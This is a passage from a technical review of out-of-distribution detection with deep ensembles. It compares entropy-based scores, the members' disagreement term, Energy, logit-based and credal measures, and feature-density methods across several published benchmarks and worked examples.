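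Xia and Bouganis point out that demonstrations that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs tend to use toy data with few dimensions. The pattern also holds on average for photographs. In the deep ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues trained, mean disagreement was more than seven times as high on SVHN digits as on CIFAR-10. But the average entropy also rose, from 0.099 to 0.552, so the rise in disagreement doesn't show which score separates the two datasets better.

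### When disagreement should be the better score

The case for disagreement is strongest when some ordinary inputs are ambiguous, as in Mukhoti and colleagues' Dirty-MNIST dataset. Half of it is ordinary MNIST digits, and the other half is 60,000 generated digits that people could read as more than one number. The out-of-distribution inputs are Fashion-MNIST clothing images.

*Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) uses this dataset to explain why entropy can fail. A single network should be uncertain about an ambiguous digit and may be just as uncertain about a shoe, so its entropy separates the digits from the clothing poorly. The disagreement term should be low for ambiguous digits, because members that have learned that a digit is ambiguous all make the same prediction.

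An example with two members and two classes shows when this works. Suppose both members give the classes probabilities (1, 0) on a clear input and (0.5, 0.5) on an ambiguous one. On an unfamiliar input, the members are either opposed, giving (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), or undecided, both giving (0.5, 0.5). The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones, with ties counting as half.

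| Ordinary inputs | Members on unfamiliar inputs | Average entropy | Entropy of the average | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all clear | opposed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| all clear | undecided | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| half clear, half ambiguous | opposed | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| half clear, half ambiguous | undecided | 75% | 75% | 50% |

The disagreement term is the best score only if ordinary inputs are often ambiguous and the members make confident, conflicting predictions on unfamiliar ones. If the members' individual predictions on unfamiliar inputs are uncertain, the disagreement term is no better than guessing. The entropy of the average is never the worst of the three. Real data doesn't fit these cases exactly, but most photographs in the usual benchmarks have one clear label, so the first two rows are probably closer to those experiments than the last two.

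### Five networks and nine kinds of unfamiliar image

Xia and Bouganis tested the expectation on full-size photographs in 2022. They trained five ResNet-50 networks for 90 epochs on ImageNet-200, which contains 200 of the ImageNet classes. The networks had an average error rate of 19.0%, and the ensemble had 16.3%. They then measured how well several scores separated the ImageNet-200 test photographs from nine sets of images that belong to none of the 200 classes:

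- Near-ImageNet-200, with other ImageNet classes that resemble the 200
- Caltech-45 and OpenImage-O, two collections of photographs of other things
- iNaturalist, with photographs of plants and animals
- Textures, with close-ups of surfaces
- Colonoscopy, with frames from medical videos
- Colorectal, with microscope images of cancer tissue
- Noise, with random pixels
- ImageNet-O, with images that a trained network classifies confidently although they belong to none of its classes

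The table gives the FPR@95 in percent, where lower is better and guessing gives 95. The row for the other five sets is calculated from the four sets above it and the overall means.

| Out-of-distribution images | Entropy, single network | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement term | Average Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 82.3 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 80.5 |
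| Caltech-45 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 79.4 | 48.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 70.8 | 67.8 | 66.5 | 78.4 | 57.4 |
| iNaturalist | 59.2 | 57.2 | 52.3 | 90.1 | 40.1 |
| Mean of the other five sets | 56.6 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 75.5 | 32.8 |
| Mean of all nine sets | 62.1 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 78.8 | 43.4 |

The disagreement term did worse than the entropy of a single network, by 17 points on average and by 31 points on iNaturalist, where it was close to chance at this threshold. Its mean AUROC was 83.5%, against 86.0% for the single network. Xia and Bouganis report that Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales had earlier, in 2021, seen it do badly on ImageNet.

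Both entropies beat the single network and scored nearly the same. The average entropy had a lower mean FPR@95, 57.5% against 58.0%, but the entropy of the average had a higher mean AUROC, 88.2% against 88.1%. Xia and Bouganis had only one ensemble, so we don't know how much these figures would vary between ensembles. For single networks, two standard deviations of the FPR@95 were 3.5 points on iNaturalist and 23 on the noise images, so a mean difference of half a point is no reason to prefer either entropy.

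Which entropy works better seems to depend on the images. The average of the members' entropies had the lower FPR@95 on all four photograph sets in the upper rows, by 4.9 points on iNaturalist. Averaged over the other five sets, the entropy of the averaged prediction had the lower FPR@95 by about half a point.

### Why uncertain members hide their disagreement

According to Xia and Bouganis, the disagreement term fails because most unfamiliar photographs make every member uncertain, which limits how far the members can disagree.

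Suppose an ensemble of two members classifies a strange photograph into one of ten classes. One member gives class 1 a probability of 0.2, the other gives class 2 a probability of 0.2, and each spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over the other nine classes. The average of their entropies is 2.258 and the entropy of their average is 2.280, so the disagreement term is only 0.022. On an ordinary photograph, the members give two of the classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The average entropy is then 0.499, the entropy of the average is 0.562, and the disagreement term is 0.063. Both entropies are much higher for the strange photograph, but the disagreement term is higher for the ordinary one, even though both members favour the same class there.

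The study describes the average entropy as "much lower" on out-of-distribution data, which must be a mistake. The detector flags inputs with high scores, so an AUROC of 88% means that the average entropy was usually higher on the unfamiliar images. The study's explanation also depends on this, because it attributes low disagreement to high average entropy.

This mechanism is compatible with the strong positive correlation between average entropy and disagreement that Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet. They computed that correlation on ordinary test photographs, most of which have low average entropy, so both scores can rise together. The limit matters for photographs on which all members are very uncertain, and these are much more common among unfamiliar images.

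If this mechanism is right, disagreement should work better on unfamiliar images that leave the members confident. ImageNet-O tests this because its makers chose images that a trained network classified confidently. It was the only one of the nine sets on which the disagreement term did best. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images and therefore had room to disagree. They compare this to a finding by Malinin and Gales on machine translation, where models sometimes copy an unfamiliar input with great confidence instead of translating it. Measures of disagreement detected these cases.

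The ImageNet-O result is useful to someone worried about confident mistakes, but it may be a poor guide to typical unfamiliar inputs. The images were selected by a network's confidence, which puts entropy at a disadvantage. They are also hard for every score. The entropy of the average had an FPR@95 of 77.5 on them, compared with 31.6 on the colonoscopy frames.

### Whether disagreement adds anything to the average entropy

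The entropy of the averaged prediction is the average of the members' entropies plus a term for their disagreement. It can detect unfamiliar inputs better than the average entropy only if disagreement contains information about unfamiliarity that the average entropy lacks.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. They compared ordinary test photographs with shifted ones from the same classes. Some shifted sets contain new photographs that other researchers collected by the original procedure (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2). Others come from a different source (CINIC-10) or are corrupted copies of the originals. They measured disagreement by the summed variance and each member's uncertainty by the matching Brier quantity, one minus the sum of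 the squared probabilities.

The variance was higher on the shifted photographs, as the usual account predicts. Abe and colleagues then compared photographs with the same average member uncertainty and found nearly the same expected variance on ordinary and shifted ones. In every combination of network and dataset, the difference was at most a few percentage points or wasn't statistically significant. The members disagreed more on shifted photographs because they were individually more uncertain about them.

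We can work out what this implies for the choice of score. Write $A$ for the average entropy and $D$ for the disagreement term, and suppose that inputs with the same $A$ have the same distribution of $D$ whether they are familiar or not. The ratio of the probabilities of seeing a given pair of values is then

$$\frac{p(A, D \mid \text{OOD})}{p(A, D \mid \text{ID})} = \frac{p(A \mid \text{OOD})\, p(D \mid A)}{p(A \mid \text{ID})\, p(D \mid A)} = \frac{p(A \mid \text{OOD})}{p(A \mid \text{ID})}$$

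By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by this ratio gives the best possible detector that uses $A$ and $D$. The disagreement term cancels, so the best detector needs only the average entropy. If the ratio rises steadily with $A$, ranking inputs by $A$ is optimal, and adding $D$ cannot improve it. Disagreement alone can still detect unfamiliar inputs to some extent because it tends to rise with $A$, but it is a noisy substitute.

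Abe and colleagues tested photographs of known classes, and the members might behave differently on images of new ones. Xia and Bouganis plotted the same relationship for their images and also found that, at a given average entropy, disagreement was much the same on ImageNet-200 and on the unfamiliar sets. Textures was an exception. Its images had slightly higher disagreement at the same average entropy, and the entropy of the average detected them better than the average entropy did. On iNaturalist, where they found no such difference, adding the disagreement term made detection worse. These results closely match the argument above.

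To find out what disagreement measures, Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network of about the same overall quality. For each photograph, they calculated how much both models improved on the Brier score of one ResNet-18. The ensemble and the wider network helped on largely the same photographs. Since the summed variance equals the expected improvement from averaging, it seems to mark inputs on which a better model would do better. Many of these are difficult but ordinary photographs, which is a reason not to treat disagreement as a sign that an input is unlike the training data.

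### An ensemble as several detectors

If disagreement adds so little, ensembles must detect unfamiliar inputs better than one network for another reason. Xia and Bouganis argue that each member is a separate detector, and that averaging the members cancels some of their mistakes, as it does in classification.

They support this with a short argument. Turn the score $U^{(m)}$ of each member into a probability that the input is out-of-distribution:

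$$q^{(m)} = a\,U^{(m)} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ only have to keep the result between 0 and 1. For entropy with K classes, $a = 1/\ln K$ and $b = 0$ would do. Because the formula is linear, averaging the scores is the same as averaging the probabilities $q^{(m)}$. The function $-\ln q$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the log loss of the averaged detector on an unfamiliar input is at most the average log loss of the members' detectors:

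$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m q^{(m)}\right) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln q^{(m)}$$

The same holds for familiar inputs with $1 - q^{(m)}$ in place of $q^{(m)}$. Suppose two members give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being unfamiliar. Their log losses are 0.105 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.655, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.511.

The inequality applies to the log loss, not to AUROC or FPR@95. It compares the ensemble with the average member, so the best single member could still be a better detector than the ensemble. It also applies only to scores that we average over the members, which excludes the entropy of the averaged prediction. To explain the good results of that score, we also need to observe that it mostly follows the average entropy.

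If averaging entropies helps because it combines detectors, averaging other scores should help about as much. Xia and Bouganis tested this with Energy. Averaging the members' Energies lowered the mean FPR@95 from 47.7 to 43.4, a drop of 4.3 points. This is close to the 4.6-point drop from averaging entropies, from 62.1 to 57.5.

Changing the score mattered much more than adding members. A single network with Energy had a mean FPR@95 of 47.7, ten points lower than five networks with either entropy. Someone who can run only one network but has access to its logits may do better than someone who runs five and uses their probabilities. This advantage depends on how much the images differ from the training data. On Near-ImageNet-200, whose classes resemble the known ones, averaged Energy had an AUROC of 77.6%, below the 79.8% of the average entropy.

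### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Schweighofer and colleagues compared the scores on small images, using the same ten-member ensembles as for error detection. For each of the four training datasets, they took out-of-distribution images from the other three and from LSUN, which gave sixteen pairs of datasets.

Averaged over the dataset pairs, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the mean cross-entropy between members had the highest AUROC. A measure of disagreement did best on only one pair, with Tiny-ImageNet as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the unfamiliar one. Schweighofer and colleagues note that this contradicts a common assumption, and they suggest that entropy does well because the datasets contain little noise. Their explanation fits the two-member example, where entropy fails if ordinary inputs are ambiguous.

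They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty often matters most for detecting unfamiliar inputs. This conclusion depends partly on how they label the scores, because their framework counts the entropy of the average, one of the two winning scores, as both aleatoric and total. Both winning scores include some disagreement, while the average entropy leaves it out and did slightly worse. On these small images, adding some disagreement to the average entropy therefore helped, though disagreement alone was a weak score.

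This differs a little from the ImageNet-200 results, where adding disagreement had no consistent effect. The most likely explanation is the data, because members trained on ten classes of small images probably make confident, conflicting predictions on unfamiliar images more often than members that choose among 200 classes. Ensemble size is a less convincing explanation, because it probably changes the size of the disagreement term more than how the term ranks inputs.

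### Corrupted photographs

Corrupted photographs are a milder test, because the images still belong to classes seen in training. Schweighofer and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as noise and blur to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They averaged the AUROC for telling corrupted from clean images over fifteen kinds of corruption. The measures of disagreement did better than the entropies at the middle levels, and the two groups did equally well at the highest level.

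The mechanism that Xia and Bouganis describe may explain this. Each member may still classify a moderately corrupted image confidently, but different members may pick different classes. Heavy corruption would make each member uncertain, so disagreement would lose its advantage.

Mucsányi and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where the average entropy was usually the better score. They mixed clean test photographs with an equal number of corrupted ones at severity level two out of five, which is enough to lower an ordinary network's accuracy by 27%. The shallow ensemble was the best of the methods that produce several predictions, but it did no better than an ordinary single network when they used the score that the entropy split prescribes instead of the best one.

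Aldomà and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 photographs and found that disagreement was very similar on the clean and noisy versions. Their small networks were not very accurate, so the members probably disagreed on many clean photographs too. Schweighofer and colleagues used larger networks and trained them for longer, which may be why disagreement was a clearer signal in their CIFAR-10 experiment. Mucsányi and colleagues used a dataset with a thousand classes and many ambiguous photographs. None of the three studies varied these conditions separately, so the explanation is a guess.

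### Measuring disagreement in the logits

The disagreement term may do badly because it is computed from probabilities, which can be nearly equal even when the members' logits differ widely. Raina argues that softmax probabilities are often miscalibrated and that the logits contain more useful information. For example, two members with logits (10, 0) and (20, 0) both give class 1 a probability very close to 1, so the disagreement term is almost exactly zero, even though the second member's logit for class 1 is twice the first's.

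Raina's scores use the logit that each member assigns to the ensemble's predicted class. The steps for the main one are:

1. Replace any negative logit by a tiny positive number.
2. Divide each member's logit by the sum over all members, which gives weights $\eta_m$ that add up to 1.
3. Compute $1 / \sum_m \eta_m^2$.

This score is M if all M members have the same logit and close to 1 if one logit is much larger than the others, so a low value indicates disagreement. For logits of 10 and 20, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3 and the score is 1.8, slightly below the maximum of 2. The other two scores are the entropy of the weights and the standard deviation of the logarithms of the logits. Doubling every logit changes none of the three scores, so unlike Energy, they measure only the relative differences between the members' logits, not their size.

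Raina tested the scores on Bayesian neural networks, which learn a bell-shaped distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Drawing 500 sets of weights from these distributions gave 500 members. For the network trained on MNIST, the unfamiliar images showed clothing, letters and other characters. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, they showed house numbers, CIFAR-100 objects, scenes and textures. Each test used 5,000 familiar and 5,000 unfamiliar images.

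The logit scores did much better than the disagreement term on some of Raina's tests and equally well on the rest. Across the tests, they were about as good as the entropy of the averaged prediction, so measuring disagreement in the logits removed its disadvantage but didn't produce a better detector.

These results may not carry over to deep ensembles. All 500 members come from one learned distribution, whereas the members of a deep ensemble are trained separately. For CIFAR-10, Raina also multiplied the standard deviations in the last layer by 100 to make the members differ more. Any score based on disagreement depends on a setting like this, which a developer would have to tune without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

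### A benchmark in which disagreement beats a single network

The results of the 2026 *probly* benchmark seem to favour disagreement. Hofman and colleagues scored unfamiliar images by each method's own measure of epistemic uncertainty, which for a deep ensemble is the disagreement term. For ImageNet, they separated near sets, whose classes are easily confused with the known ones, from far sets (iNaturalist and Textures), and they divided the CIFAR-10 sets similarly. The table gives the AUROC averaged over three runs.

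| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SubEnsemble | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
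| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The deep ensemble scored higher than the single network in all four columns. The difference was clearest on the far ImageNet sets, where the ensemble scored 0.820 and the single network 0.779, each with a standard deviation of at most 0.003. On the near ImageNet sets, the difference was 0.006. This seems to reverse the 2022 result, in which disagreement did worse than the entropy of a single network.

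Disagreement looks bad in Xia and Bouganis's study and good in *probly* largely because the earlier study compared it with stronger single networks. With entropy, Xia and Bouganis's single networks had AUROCs of 89.6% on iNaturalist and 88.7% on Textures, while the single network in *probly* reached 77.9% on the same two sources. The disagreement term changed much less. It scored 82.0% on iNaturalist in the earlier study and averaged 82.0% over both sources in *probly*.

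Several things may have weakened the single network in *probly*. It had to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of 200, and *probly* fine-tuned a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. The network's probabilities also seem to have been badly scaled. Temperature scaling raised its AUROC on the far sets from 0.779 to 0.803, which closed more than half of the gap to the deep ensemble. On the near sets, the scaled network scored slightly higher than the deep ensemble.

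We also can't tell from the benchmark which ensemble score is best, because Hofman and colleagues did not use the deep ensemble's two entropies for this task. Their comparison supports running an ensemble instead of one unscaled network. In the studies that compared the scores on the same members, the entropies usually did better.

The credal wrapper comes closest to such a comparison here, since it uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. Its epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy minus the lowest among all predictions within these ranges. This score beat the disagreement term in all four columns.

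The credal measure, which is the highest entropy within the ranges minus the lowest, is large whenever one member is confident and another is not, even if they prefer the same class. The disagreement term can be small in that case. For the pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the highest entropy is 0.673 and the lowest is 0.325, so the credal measure is 0.348, while the disagreement term is only 0.063. For the opposed pair, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the highest entropy is 0.693 and the lowest is again 0.325, so both measures equal 0.368. The credal measure responds to differences in how uncertain the members are, which may be why it detects more unfamiliar images.

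Disagreement is also useful only when the members differ. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than guessing for SubEnsemble, whose members share most of their network. BatchEnsemble did worse than the single network on both groups of ImageNet sets. Shared pretrained weights may have lowered the deep ensemble's result on ImageNet.

### Scoring the input instead of the prediction

All of the ensemble scores are computed from the members' predicted label probabilities. Aldomà and colleagues argue that these probabilities are the wrong basis for finding inputs unlike the training data. A prediction can have high entropy because the input's label is ambiguous or because the input is unlike anything in the training data, and no function of the label probabilities can reliably distinguish the two cases.

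They illustrate this with their five small CIFAR-10 networks and a test set of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% SVHN digits. The digits were concentrated among the images whose averaged prediction had the highest entropy, but many photographs had equally high entropy, so a threshold that rejected most of the digits would have rejected these photographs too. Disagreement among the networks was not systematically higher on the digits than on the photographs.

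They also removed the most uncertain images step by step and measured accuracy on the rest. The disagreement term gave the worst results, and average entropy and the maximum-probability score did better. An oracle that combined the prediction with the true probability of encountering each image did much better than all of them. No real system has access to that probability, so the oracle shows only how much an ideal measure of unfamiliarity could add. Aldomà and colleagues propose estimating the probability and treating the estimate as a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the input belongs to the domain.

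Estimating the probability of a whole image is very hard. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that image-generating models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the images they were trained on. A common alternative is to measure how close a network's internal features for an image are to its features for the training images. DDU does this with one network by fitting a Gaussian to the features of each class.

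Such methods have uneven results. In *probly*, DDU scored higher than the deep ensemble's disagreement on the far CIFAR-10 sets, 0.935 against 0.928, and needed only one network. On the near ImageNet sets it scored 0.681, far below an ordinary network's 0.777. Mucsányi and colleagues found DDU the worst of their methods at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis score, another method of this kind, was the best, but they fitted it to corruptions of the same severity as those in the test. Its advantage disappeared one severity level higher.
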